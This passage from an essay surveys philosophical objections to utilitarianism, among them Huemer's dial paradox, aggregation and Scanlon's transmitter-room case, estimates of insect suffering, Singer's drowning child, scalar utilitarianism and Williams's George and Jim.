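Alternatively, she might scale the threshold down in proportion to the risk. If a certain killing needs 1,000 lives to justify it, a 1 in 500 risk of killing someone needs two. Each ambulance run saves only one, so the ambulances could not run, and on average 500 patients would die for every road death prevented. She could avoid this by lowering the threshold to 500, but then she would have to let the surgeon kill the young man to save 500 people. If the ambulances were more dangerous, she would have to lower the threshold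 further. An absolutist has a worse problem, because if no number of lives can justify a killing, it is hard to see how any number could justify a risk of killing.

Her best answer is that pedestrians also benefit from the ambulances. Each is much more likely to need one than to be hit by one, so each has reason to accept the risk in advance, whereas the young man has directly refused the surgeon. This difference is real, but the earlier reasoning about the six people who do not know whose organs are healthy applies here. Before anyone falls ill, each citizen may also be more likely to need an organ than to be killed by a surgeon for theirs. She has to explain why a reason to accept the risk in advance would justify the ambulances but not the surgeon.

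### Huemer's objections to both sides

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, has written both a difficult puzzle for deontologists and a well-known case against utilitarianism. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) describes a prison where two men are being unjustly tortured with electric current. Mary cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials.

| What Mary turns | Prisoner A's pain | Prisoner B's pain |
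|---|---|---|
| First dial only | 1 unit more | 2 units less |
| Second dial only | 2 units less | 1 unit more |
| Both dials | 1 unit less | 1 unit less |

Turning the first dial hurts A in order to help B, and turning the second hurts B in order to help A. A deontologist forbids each act for the same reason that she forbids the surgeon to operate. Each is wrong whether or not Mary also does the other, and it seems that two wrong acts of this kind cannot be right together. But turning both dials leaves both men better off and harms nobody else.

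A deontologist could say that the prisoners would agree to the two adjustments together. Huemer replies that they might not, because each man would most like Mary to turn only the dial that helps him and might refuse to consent to anything else. The deontologist could instead say that a constraint forbids leaving anyone worse off than if the agent had stayed away. This permits Mary to turn both dials, but it would also permit a surgeon to save a man's life in the morning and take his organs in the afternoon, since the man would be no worse off than if the surgeon had stayed at home.

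In 2009 Huemer thought that consequentialism gave the most natural solution, but his later essay "Why I Am Not a Utilitarian", which Bentham's Bulldog quotes and answers, rejects the utilitarian version of it. Besides the surgeon, his counterexamples include a promise to a dying friend, which a utilitarian should break whenever doing so does more good, and a cookie, which she should give to a serial killer instead of Mother Teresa if he would enjoy it more. He argues that a utilitarian who does not trust moral intuitions has no reason to believe that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that she should care about anyone but herself. If she does trust them, he says, she has to count each of these cases against her theory.

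Bentham's Bulldog trusts intuitions but trusts general principles more than reactions to particular cases, pointing out that people once tolerated slavery. Huemer, who had anticipated this argument, says it isn't obvious that utilitarians rely on the more general intuitions. They often appeal to cases themselves, such as Peter Singer's child drowning in a shallow pond, and "individuals have rights" is as general as any of their principles.

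Chappell answers that deontologists do worse on the intuitions that matter most. He finds it wild to claim that keeping a deathbed promise is more important than many innocent lives. When a reader asked whether this was more than an expression of disbelief, Chappell replied that the deontologist's claims sound much less plausible when restated in terms of what is important. But a deontologist need not accept the restatement, because she can say that breaking the promise would be wrong without saying that the promise matters more than the lives. A moderate deontologist can even allow people to break a promise when enough lives depend on it.

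In a passage quoted on Econlib, Huemer admits that moderate deontology, the view he favors, has to draw seemingly arbitrary lines and seems to allow two wrong acts to combine into an acceptable one. He still judges its problems "to be the least bad".

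## Adding up the interests of different people

Many people who think the surgeon must not operate say the mistake is to add the lives together, because they belong to six different people and nobody experiences the total. Critics often fail to separate this complaint from two others, that utilitarians do not care who gets how much and that they let the trivial wishes of a crowd outweigh one person's agony. Noah Smith's essay moves from the insatiable man to the tortured victim as if both showed the same fault. But one of these complaints can apply to a theory when another does not. For example, prioritarians care about who gets how much, but they add up benefits to different people just as utilitarians do.

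### A cost to one person and a benefit to another

John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought its supporters took a rule that is sensible for one person, who accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and applied it to society as if it were a single person. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that this criticism would discredit only one argument for the theory. Another argument, Harsanyi's theorem, starts from what is good for each individual.

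The objection is stronger when aimed at what the theory permits. A woman who goes to the dentist suffers for her own later benefit. But when the surgeon takes the young man's organs, he is harmed and other people benefit. Robert Nozick said that using someone like this ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has", and that he gets nothing in return that outweighs his loss.

Each of the five patients also has only one life. Chappell and Meissner argue that the demand for compensation comes close to egoism, because it assumes that only a benefit to me can justify a burden on me. Hardly anyone believes that. People who support taxing high incomes to help those in need already accept uncompensated burdens, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out, and Rawls's own principles would impose many on the wealthy.

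This refutes the idea that every burden needs compensation, but it doesn't settle how large an uncompensated burden people must bear. The textbook adds that others may use us for someone's benefit if morality requires us to accept that use, since nobody has a right to veto what she is obliged to allow. A critic can agree about taxes and still deny that morality requires the young man to give up his life, which returns the two sides to their disagreement about the surgeon. Nozick's remark vividly expresses the objection of someone who already thinks the operation is wrong, but it gives a utilitarian little independent reason to agree.

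### People as containers

Critics of utilitarianism have borrowed an image from Singer, himself a utilitarian. He wrote that, on the utilitarian view, sentient beings are like vessels for something valuable, and it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, takes this charge more seriously than the demand for compensation. He imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. She sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie makes a deep moral mistake but denies that utilitarians have to make it.

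Connie wants only a large total, and she values each person's happiness as a part of it. A utilitarian can instead hold that Bob's happiness and Sally's are separate goods, equally weighty and each worth wanting for its own sake. Such a utilitarian will feel torn over the antidote. She may still decide that a large benefit to Sally outweighs a small harm to Bob, but the benefit doesn't cancel the harm, and she will regret the harm for Bob's sake. An art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others regrets the lost painting in the same way, whereas nobody regrets spending $5 to earn $10.

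Chappell answers a related charge, that utilitarians care about pleasure and not about the people who feel it. Suppose a utilitarian who wants to relieve Bob's pain came to believe that the pain was good for him. She would still try to remove it if she cared only about reducing the amount of pain in the world, but she would stop if she cared about pain because it is bad for the person who has it. Utilitarians can care about pain in the second way, which fits better with the welfarist claim that only well-being matters.

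Treating each person's good as separate leaves some awkward cases. A utilitarian cannot have a particular wish for the good of a stranger she has never heard of. Chappell says that her general concern for strangers stands in for the particular wishes she would form if she knew them. This does not work for people who may never exist, since there is nobody in particular for her to know. He suggests that she can still have two separate wishes, one for Bill to have a happy child and one for Max to have one. He adds that if even this fails for people in the distant future, it fails for every moral theory.

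If people matter only as vessels for well-being, painlessly killing someone to make room for a slightly happier substitute is an improvement, because the total goes up. Chappell responds by counting the thwarting of a person's plans and projects as bad in itself, in addition to the good years she loses. Suppose she would have had 400 more units of well-being and her thwarted plans count for 50. A substitute with 410 units is then no improvement, but one with 460 is. So on Chappell's view, replacing her with a slightly happier person is no longer an improvement, but replacing her with a much happier one still is, unless the plans count for a great deal more.

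None of this changes what a utilitarian does, since Connie and the torn utilitarian would distribute the antidote and the organs in the same way. Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts. His argument concerns only whether it treats people as mere means to a total. The young man on the operating table might prefer a surgeon who regretted killing him, but that regret would not answer his objection to being killed.

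### Who gets how much

A person can care about each individual separately and still share things out badly. *The equality objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) reports that many critics think justice requires concern for how well-being is distributed as well as how much there is. In practice, utilitarians often agree with these critics about money, as in Smith's example of Musk's billion.

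Suppose Ana earns $80,000 and Ben $20,000, and every doubling of a person's income adds 10 units to their well-being. Moving $30,000 from Ana to Ben lowers her well-being by 6.78 units and raises his by 13.22, so a utilitarian would share the money equally.

Real transfers lose some of the money, because taxes are expensive to collect and people may work less when they keep less of what they earn. In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun compared such transfers to carrying money in a leaky bucket. If half the money is lost, the figures change.

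| Arrangement | Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's change | Ben's change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no leak | $50,000 | $50,000 | −6.78 | +13.22 | +6.44 |
| Half leaks, small transfer | $60,000 | $30,000 | −4.15 | +5.85 | +1.70 |
| Half leaks, equal shares | $40,000 | $40,000 | −10.00 | +10.00 | 0 |

The utilitarian stops when Ana has twice as much as Ben, because at that point a dollar does her as much good as half a dollar does him. For the utilitarian, continuing until they have equal shares would be no better than leaving things alone. Someone who values equality for its own sake would go further, and how much further depends on the weight she gives it. She also has to say that burning part of Ana's income would be an improvement in one respect, even if it helped nobody. Most egalitarians accept this but think the burning would make things worse overall.

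Amartya Sen identified a more troubling case in which the utilitarian argument for equality fails. In 1973 he considered a person who gets less well-being than another from any given income, perhaps because of a disability. Suppose Ben has such a disability and gets half as much well-being as Ana from each doubling of income. If they have $90,000 to share and none is lost in the transfer, the formula gives Ana $60,000 and Ben $30,000. A utilitarian can reply that disabilities usually work the other way, since money for a wheelchair or a carer may do far more for Ben than a new car does for Ana. That is often true, but Sen's point is that where it isn't, utilitarianism requires giving Ben less.

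In Nozick's extreme case, a "utility monster" always gains more from what others give up than they lose, so a utilitarian must give it everything, including our lives. Derek Parfit replied that we can't imagine such a creature, whose life would have to be millions of times better than any human life, and that our reaction to it therefore proves little. Chappell responded in 2021 by supposing that the monster starts out in unimaginable agony, which our sacrifices relieve. Helping it then seems much less absurd, although the arithmetic is the same. But the contrast may only show that people want to help whoever is worst off. That would support prioritarians, who would relieve the monster in agony but could give far less weight to making a blissful monster happier.

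In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city is prosperous, kind and joyful only as long as one child stays locked in a filthy basement. Everybody knows this, and one kind word to the child would end the city's happiness. If 100,000 citizens each gain 20 units of wellbeing from this arrangement and the child loses 1,000, a utilitarian must leave the child there. Even a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the child's wellbeing, must do the same if that weight is finite and there are enough citizens.

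Unequal shares are only part of what is wrong in Omelas. The citizens also use the child as a means, so people who believe in moral constraints have an objection that wouldn't apply if the child were merely ill. And if the child were released, each citizen would lose only the difference between a wonderful life and an ordinary one. Many readers would hesitate to release the child if doing so would instead kill all 100,000 citizens. The size of each citizen's loss seems to matter to them, apart from the total.

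### One great harm against many small ones

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon isolated this point with an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is in severe pain. Rescuing him now would interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying; otherwise he must wait an hour. Most people think the station should rescue Jones at once, however many are watching.

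Suppose waiting the hour would reduce Jones's well-being by 1,000 units, and interrupting the match would reduce each viewer's by 0.01. A utilitarian would let the match run if there were more than 100,000 viewers. Scanlon instead compares the claims of individuals. No single viewer could object to the interruption nearly as strongly as Jones could object to the wait, and Scanlon does not let the viewers combine their complaints into a stronger one.

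Parfit thought that Jones should come first because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This is a prioritarian reason, and it is compatible with adding up people's interests. To test it against the view that interests should not be added, he imagined small benefits that go to the worse off. It would be better to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than fifty more years to one adult, but a strict comparison of individuals would favor the adult. Likewise, nobody should take a dollar from each of a billion poor people to give a rich man a billion dollars. These cases count heavily against refusing to add at all, but they give less support to Parfit's account of Jones. If Jones's pain gets a thousand times the weight of a viewer's pleasure, the station should keep showing the match to an audience of more than 100 million, and a World Cup final draws more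 than that.

Utilitarians can say that our judgement about Jones is unreliable because people have a poor sense of large numbers. Chappell and Meissner point out that we react in much the same way to a million competing interests as to a billion. That is a good reason to distrust a guess about how many viewers would be enough, but a weaker reason to reject the judgement that no number would be, since someone who holds that view isn't estimating a number.

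The American utilitarian Alastair Norcross argued in the late 1990s that we already accept some deaths for the sake of small conveniences. A lower speed limit would prevent some deaths and delay drivers by only a few minutes, yet few people think governments must impose one. People also drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. On American roads, somebody dies for roughly every 80 million miles driven. If eight million people each drive ten miles for pills, we should expect about one death, yet hardly anyone thinks they should all stay home with their headaches.

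The natural reply is that each driver runs a tiny risk for his own relief, while Jones is in agony for the sake of other people. But the person who dies may be a pedestrian without a headache. Arguably, pedestrians also benefit from living where people may drive, as they benefit from ambulances. A similar argument could apply to viewers and technicians. If any of us might have been Jones, a rule against interrupting matches might give each of us years of unbroken football in return for a minute chance of a terrible hour. People who think it is reasonable to accept the risk from cars in advance, but still insist on rescuing Jones, have to explain why it matters so much that we now know who he is.

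Norcross also argued step by step:

1. For every harm from death down to a mild headache, there is a slightly milder harm which would be worse overall if enough more people suffered it.
2. If one outcome is worse than another, and that one is worse than a third, then the first outcome is worse than the third.
3. A limited number of such steps leads from death to a mild headache.
4. So some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

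One death might be less bad than ten people losing both legs, for instance, and ten such injuries less bad than a hundred people losing one leg. If the number of victims rises tenfold at each step, ten steps take us from one death to ten billion headaches. Each step looks reasonable, but most people find it absurd to conclude that one death is less bad than ten billion headaches. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, respond by rejecting the premise that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Most others regard that premise as part of what "worse" means. Norcross accepts the conclusion.

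Others defend limited aggregation, on which we may add up smaller claims only if they are close enough in strength to the largest claim against them. Many lost legs can then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. This matches common judgements about pairs of options fairly well, but it has trouble with three. Suppose you can save one person's life, prevent 1,000 people from losing a leg, or prevent a million people from breaking an arm. Say that a broken arm is close enough to a lost leg to count against it but too minor to count against a death. If only the legs and the arms are at stake, then on this view you should help the million. If the dying person is there too, the arms no longer count, and you should help the 1,000, because that many lost legs can outweigh a death. Oddly, then, your choice between the legs and the arms depends on someone you will not save in either case.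 Defenders of the view can accept this, on the ground that the dying person's claim changes which other claims count.

Parfit raised a different puzzle for people who ignore small benefits. He considered the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people one more minute each. If a community of a little over a million people applied this principle once on behalf of each member, everyone would gain a year. If they had instead given the minute to everyone else each time, everyone would have gained about two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes. Following the principle would therefore leave everyone about a year worse off.

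Chappell and Meissner extend this to a choice made only once. They argue that the expected value of a minute doesn't depend on what happens in the other choices. Since all the rounds are alike, if a million rounds of minutes are better than a million rounds of years, each round of minutes must be better too. Among the million people who get an extra minute, a few will finish a letter or say goodbye to a son who arrives just in time.

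A critic can accept the point about repeated choices without accepting that it extends to a single choice. When the community makes the choice a million times, whoever misses out on a year in one round gets two years back in minutes from the other rounds. In a single choice, the person who misses out gets nothing back. The argument therefore persuades only people who already think that compensation is irrelevant, and Nozick's followers think it is what matters. The puzzle does show that nobody should adopt the principle as a standing policy, and most government choices about health are standing policies.

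### Insects

"Insects Matter More Than People," by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, prompted Noah Smith's essay. Adelstein called his own view a minority one. He multiplies three figures: the number of insects per person, the probability that insects can suffer, and how intensely they suffer compared with us.

$$R = \frac{N}{H} \times p \times s$$

$N$ is the number of insects, $H$ the number of people, $p$ the probability that insects are sentient, and $s$ the intensity of an insect's suffering as a fraction of ours. If $R$ is above 1, insects account for more expected suffering than people do, assuming that both suffer for a similar share of their time. Because $p$ applies to insects as a group, a value of 50 per cent does not mean that half of them feel pain.

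Beijer (2026), in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, quotes Adelstein as putting the odds that insects feel pain at over 50 per cent. Adelstein's earlier essay, *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue In The World*, puts the number of insects at $10^{18}$, counting spiders and shrimp as insects, and cites a detailed report's estimate that they suffer on average about 10 per cent as intensely as we do. That is 125 million insects for each of the world's eight billion people.

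| Inputs | Probability of sentience | Intensity | Insect suffering for each unit of human suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelstein's | 50% | 10% | 6,250,000 |
| Sceptical about sentience | 1% | 10% | 125,000 |
| Sceptical about intensity too | 1% | 1% | 12,500 |
| Intensity in proportion to neurons | 50% | 0.0003% | 188 |
| In proportion to neurons, sceptical about sentience | 1% | 0.0003% | 3.75 |
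| Break-even | 1% | 0.00008% | 1 |

The neuron rows compare an ant's 250,000 neurons with a person's 86 billion. Neuron counts may be a poor guide, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person and few people think it suffers three times as much. The number of insects is also uncertain. *Amazing insect statistics*, a forum post relaying figures from the Smithsonian, gives ten quintillion insects in total and 200 million per person, which cannot both be right for eight billion people. But even an error of a hundred times would leave most of the rows far above 1.

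So a critic who disputes the probability would have to lower it enormously to defeat the argument. Beijer objects that pain in mammals depends largely on the cerebral cortex, which insects lack, and that reacting to damage is different from feeling it. He concludes that insects *probably* don't experience pain as we do. If "probably" leaves a 10 per cent chance that Adelstein is right, $R$ is still 1.25 million. The argument from the cortex is also less decisive than it sounds, because octopuses, crabs and lobsters have no cerebral cortex either, and British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, describes an open letter in which 126 academics and professionals ask the government for a clear process for reviewing evidence of sentience, which he says is mounting for some insects.

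The intensity figure has weaker support. A reader of Adelstein's earlier essay complained that its source counts traits such as learning to avoid a taste, and that an engineer could easily build an unconscious machine that did the same. A commenter on *Thinking insect suffering is the biggest deal in the world* remarked that the method of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that estimates how much different animals can suffer, makes it hard to reach a figure small enough to make even shrimp unimportant. Supporters take this as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but it could equally mean that the method cannot produce tiny numbers, even if the true figure is tiny.

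*Insects are not moderately important* argues that insects must matter enormously or not at all. Because there are so many of them, their total suffering would be moderately important only if each insect's suffering mattered by just the right amount, which would be a strange coincidence. On the formula, total insect suffering lies between a tenth of ours and ten times ours only if $p \times s$ falls between about 0.8 and 80 in a billion, and nobody has a reason to expect the true value to fall in that narrow range. However, the argument assumes that suffering adds up without limit, and someone who thinks insects are moderately important can reject that assumption.

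The conclusion depends on that assumption. There are 125 million insects for each person, so if we multiply, almost any figures for sentience and intensity lead to it. Someone who accepts Scanlon's view of the transmitter room can say that a hundred million faint discomforts never add up to one agony. Adelstein gives three answers. First, an animal that suffers 10 per cent as intensely as we do when it dies painfully is not feeling a faint discomfort. Second, even a 1 per cent chance that insects suffer a fifth as intensely as we do would mean that nearly all the world's expected extreme suffering is theirs. Third, many philosophers think that small pains do add up, so we should take seriously what follows if they are right. Vinding (2022), in *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy*, also denies that arguments from numbers have to rely on large amounts of mild suffering. He moves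 from larger animals to smaller and more numerous ones and asks why anyone who already includes chickens or fish should stop there.

The first answer is the best of the three, and it depends heavily on the intensity figure, which hardly mattered when we were simply multiplying. If the true figure is nearer 0.0003 per cent, limited aggregation excludes insects altogether. So a person's views about aggregation determine which scientific question she needs to settle.

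Multiplying by the probability is also a choice. Ball (2026), writing while laid up with back pain, accepts that insects matter if they can suffer but refuses to let "guesses and equations" outweigh suffering that is certain and severe. The formula already discounts for uncertainty, so a utilitarian will ask why he wants to discount twice. But some further discount seems necessary in some cases. The Earth contains more than $10^{51}$ electrons. If each had a one in a hundred quintillion chance of being sentient, and a hundred-quintillionth of our capacity to suffer, electrons would outweigh humanity by about twelve to one. Hardly anyone accepts this. A utilitarian can avoid it by ignoring extremely small probabilities, but that changes the formula. Such a rule would not exclude Adelstein's 50 per cent, or even 1 per cent.

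He also asks readers to correct for their lack of sympathy with small, odd-looking creatures. He pictures a United States in which you are the only ordinary human among 100 million beings who look like people but have the minds of insects, and who starve or get eaten alive every day. If they feel pain, it would be unreasonable to think that only your interests counted. But while giving these beings human faces removes the bias against odd-looking creatures, it introduces another, because we can't help attributing human feelings to anything that looks human. One reader also observed that beings with insects' minds and human bodies would collapse and starve at once.

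Even if insects matter more than people in total, it is hard to say what anyone should do about it. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, the transcript of a debate, one speaker cites estimates that humans have cut insect populations by perhaps 70 per cent, or more conservatively 10 per cent. A utilitarian who accepts Adelstein's figures must count this decline among the best things humans have ever done if most insects' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, and among the worst if they contain more pleasure. She cannot use the formula to decide which, because it measures only suffering.

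People who refuse to add up the interests of different individuals still have a problem with insects. Hurn and Badman-King (2026), in *The 'insect challenge'*, note that almost every part of modern life harms insects, so a strict right of every sentient creature not to be harmed would rule out farming as we know it and the insecticide on malaria nets. According to *Caring about bugs isn't weird*, entomologists take a milder view. They study, kill and control insects, but most would rather kill fewer and prefer methods that don't distress them. People can hold this view without adding up interests, but it gives them no way to weigh an insect's pain against human convenience.

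### Populations of different sizes

Adding up well-being is even harder when our choices determine how many people will exist. The total view ranks a vast, poor world above a small, rich one, an implication that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in 1984. The average view avoids it, but implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse if her life is slightly below average, and that adding tortured people to a world of torture makes it better if their torture is slightly milder than everyone else's. Some theorists count only the well-being above a certain positive level, so that barely good lives no longer add up to a large total. But this implies that enough of those lives would be worse than a few lives of torment. A better formula could not solve all these problems, because the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of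 conditions that nearly everyone finds obvious, one of which rules out conclusions like Parfit's. In a 2021 paper, 29 philosophers and economists agreed that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be a requirement for a theory of population. Deontologists and contract theorists do not avoid the problem by declining to rank populations, because a government that follows their principles still has to decide whether to encourage large families, which may mean choosing between many poorer lives and fewer rich ones.

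## Demands, personal ties and integrity

A utilitarian might leave the surgeon's patient, the child in Omelas and Jones in the transmitter room to suffer for the sake of others. Critics also object to what the theory requires of the utilitarian herself. They say that she must give away nearly everything she owns, love her husband only as far as loving him does good, and take part in things she abhors whenever someone else would do worse if she refused.

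### The drowning child

The complaint about money usually starts from an argument by Peter Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal had turned nine million people into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the whole world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. Singer's argument runs:

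1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving up things of much less importance, such as new clothes they don't need to keep warm.
4. So they ought to give them up and send the money.

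To support the second premise, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death. The case is still so famous that he compares being asked about it to the Rolling Stones being asked to play "Satisfaction" at every concert, according to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026).

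Singer's premises don't depend on utilitarianism. He counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice of moral importance, so someone who believes in moral constraints can accept his principle without having to break them. He also offers a weaker version, which requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we sacrifice nothing morally significant. Even this version condemns spending on fashionable clothes during a famine. A deontologist who would save the drowning child therefore has to find a relevant difference between the child and the refugees to reject his conclusion.

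Singer rejects two reasons for thinking we have less of a duty to help distant strangers than to save a child drowning in front of us. Distance may once have made it hard to help strangers effectively, but relief agencies can now do it for us. Other people's failure to help does not excuse ours either, just as it would not if several adults stood watching the child drown. Singer argues that even if £5 from everybody would be enough, we may have to give more, because not everybody gives £5.

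A *Study Guide* to the essay discusses three other differences: salience, repeatability and emergencies. The child in the pond is in front of us, which explains why ignoring her would seem more callous, but not why the refugees' lives would matter less. Emergencies are rare, and everyone gains from a custom of helping in them, since anyone may need rescuing. But such a custom mainly benefits people who can return the favour, and few would leave a child to drown because she was a foreigner passing through.

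Repeatability is the most serious of the three. GiveWell estimates that $5,500 spent on malaria nets saves a life. A person earning $80,000 could spare that, but the next $5,500 would save another life. If she judges each gift separately, no single one costs her much, and after ten she has given $55,000. If she judges them together, the weaker principle lets her stop once the total becomes a significant loss. The stronger principle doesn't, because her tenth gift still saves a life, and what she gives up still matters less than that life.

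We can estimate what the stronger principle demands by making the usual assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose she could transfer money without loss to people living on $800 a year. A dollar would do them 100 times as much good as it does her. After she had given away half her income, a dollar would still do them 50 times as much good, and the benefit would be equal only when she too was living on $800. In practice she should stop long before that, because she has to stay healthy and employed to keep giving. Singer accepts this but still concludes that, as the world is, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

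### Whether morality can ask so much

Critics reply that people aren't morally required to do this much, so any theory that implies they are is false. Singer answers that ordinary moral judgements cannot show his conclusion to be wrong, because he was criticising those judgements. This answer is inadequate, because he himself relied on an ordinary judgement about the pond, and a critic may be surer that a nurse is allowed to keep her savings than that the second premise holds without limit.

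A better reply is that not helping also harms someone. The philosopher David Sobel developed it in 2007 with the case of Joe, who has two healthy kidneys, and Sally, who will die without one. Critics say that a utilitarian asks too much of Joe by telling him to give her one. But a morality that lets him keep both kidneys also lets Sally die, and she would lose far more than he would. Calling only Joe's burden a demand assumes that a loss morality *requires* counts against it more than a loss morality *allows*. Utilitarians reject that distinction. So the objection cannot give someone who is undecided about the distinction a new reason to reject utilitarianism. Someone who accepts the distinction, as most people do, can still reasonably think that Joe may refuse.

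Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, adds that how much the theory requires depends on how bad the world is and how little other people do. Where no organised disaster relief exists, people all over the country may have to leave their work to help after a flood. Where taxes pay for a good relief service, untrained volunteers would get in the way. So supporting better institutions is often the most useful thing a person can do, and it demands much less of her than trying to save the world alone. This makes the theory's demands easier to meet in the long run, but it doesn't help someone decide this year whether to buy a car or pay for bed nets.

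### Rightness by degrees

The utilitarian Alastair Norcross thinks that by calling every act short of the best wrong, other utilitarians invite the objection that their theory demands too much. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) holds that acts are only better or worse than one another, by larger or smaller amounts. On this view, nobody has a duty to give 10 per cent, or 50, or everything, but giving more is better and there is more moral reason to do it.

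He argues that a line between right and wrong would have to matter, and that no utilitarian can think it does. Suppose that morality requires giving 10 per cent. Smith is wavering between 9 and 10 per cent, Jones between 11 and 12, and the difference for each is $5,000. If you have time to persuade only one of them, the line gives you a reason to talk to Smith, because only he might do wrong. But the $5,000 would do the same good whichever man gave it. If Jones were wavering over $5,001, a utilitarian would talk to him instead.

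Norcross thinks that drawing the line at the best possible act is just as arbitrary. We treat first place in a race as very different from second, but we also give medals to the top three, and both practices are conventions. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that Norcross cannot show that every threshold must be arbitrary. For instance, one might draw the line where giving more would make the giver's own life go badly. That line has a rationale, but a utilitarian still has to explain why strangers' interests create no duties beyond it.

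Another worry is that a morality without demands asks too little. One critic compares it to a doctor who tells a patient that she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with an operation and almost none without it, then tells her it is up to her. Norcross replies that reasons can guide people without commands. Someone who thinks cauliflower is better for her than pizza will be influenced by that when she eats, and the bigger she thinks the difference is, the stronger the influence. *Degrees and Demands* accepts that moral reasons come in degrees but argues that morality also makes demands, which sometimes come in degrees too. Ordinary moral talk supports this, since "You mustn't mug her" seems to mean more than that mugging an old lady is much worse than helping her across the road.

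On the scalar view, the donor who stops at 10 per cent has not failed in her duty. She still has far more moral reason to give than she acts on, however, and many people find that hard to accept. *Morality by degrees* (Norcross, 2020) defends the view at book length. The view offers little to someone who objects to the surgeon killing the young man, since the killing would still be the better act.

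### Blame

A utilitarian who distinguishes right acts from wrong ones can treat blame as a separate question. Sidgwick held that we should praise a quality when praising it does good, and utilitarians say the same of blame. If we scold a woman who gives a tenth of her income for not giving half, she may give nothing next year, so she may have done wrong without anyone having reason to blame her. Singer accepts that what we require of others depends partly on what will work, but he points out that expectations also change what people do, and that giving half seems absurd in a society that calls a rich man generous for giving 5 per cent.

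Bernard Williams found this account of blame unstable. Blame changes behaviour partly because the people blamed think they deserve it, so anyone who blames others only for the effects has to hide that motive. It is also hard to see how people could blame themselves for that reason. A utilitarian can reply that people deserve blame when they show too little concern for others, and that whether to express it is a separate question. The donor who gives a tenth then deserves little blame by ordinary standards, since she shows more concern than most people. Someone who understands and accepts Singer's argument but still buys a yacht is harder to excuse.

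### George and Jim

Williams (1973) made his most famous objection with two stories in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a book he shared with the act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In one, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife has to support the family, a strain that is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will push the research faster.

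Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town where soldiers have tied up twenty Indians. The captain is about to have them killed as a warning to protesters, but he offers Jim, as a foreign guest, the privilege of shooting one himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept.

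Williams says a utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. He wrote that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, though people often report that he thought Jim should refuse. He did think it would be wrong for George to take the job, but he did not mean the stories mainly as counterexamples. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* quotes Williams's later complaint that critics had misread him in this way.

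Part of Williams's objection concerns responsibility. If only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent, including what someone else does because I refused to act, as for what I do myself. Williams calls this doctrine negative responsibility. He replies that Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to shoot but would not make him do it. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying.

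A utilitarian can agree that the captain and Pedro would deserve the blame, but holds that what Jim should do depends on what will happen, even when it will happen because of someone else's wrongdoing. Almost everybody accepts this to some extent. For example, a paramedic's duties on a Saturday night depend on how many people drive drunk. Williams accepts it too, and says that Jim could hardly answer that it was none of his business. But he insists that the difference between Jim's killing someone and Pedro's doing it should count in Jim's thinking, even if other considerations outweigh it, whereas a utilitarian gives that difference no weight in itself.

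### Integrity

The rest of the objection concerns what Williams calls projects, the things people want and pursue. Some of these are commitments around which people build their lives, such as those to a person, a cause or a career. A utilitarian deciding what to do must count her own commitments as "one satisfaction among others". If other people's plans turn the sum against her commitment, she must set it aside. Williams thinks it absurd to ask this of someone, because their actions would no longer flow from the convictions with which they most closely identify. He uses "integrity" to mean this unity between a person's convictions and actions, rather than honesty.

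Williams anticipated the reply that utilitarians can add George's misery to the sum. If taking the job is best apart from George's feelings, then his guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who gives weight to mistaken feelings must also do so when a prejudiced majority hates the sight of a harmless minority, and she may have to favour removing the minority if the majority is large and upset enough. If she ignores such feelings, she must ignore George's as well. She can avoid this dilemma by counting every feeling at its real strength and arguing that expelling people hurts them far more than their presence hurts anyone else. That is usually true, but on this approach George's distress will seldom be enough to change the result.

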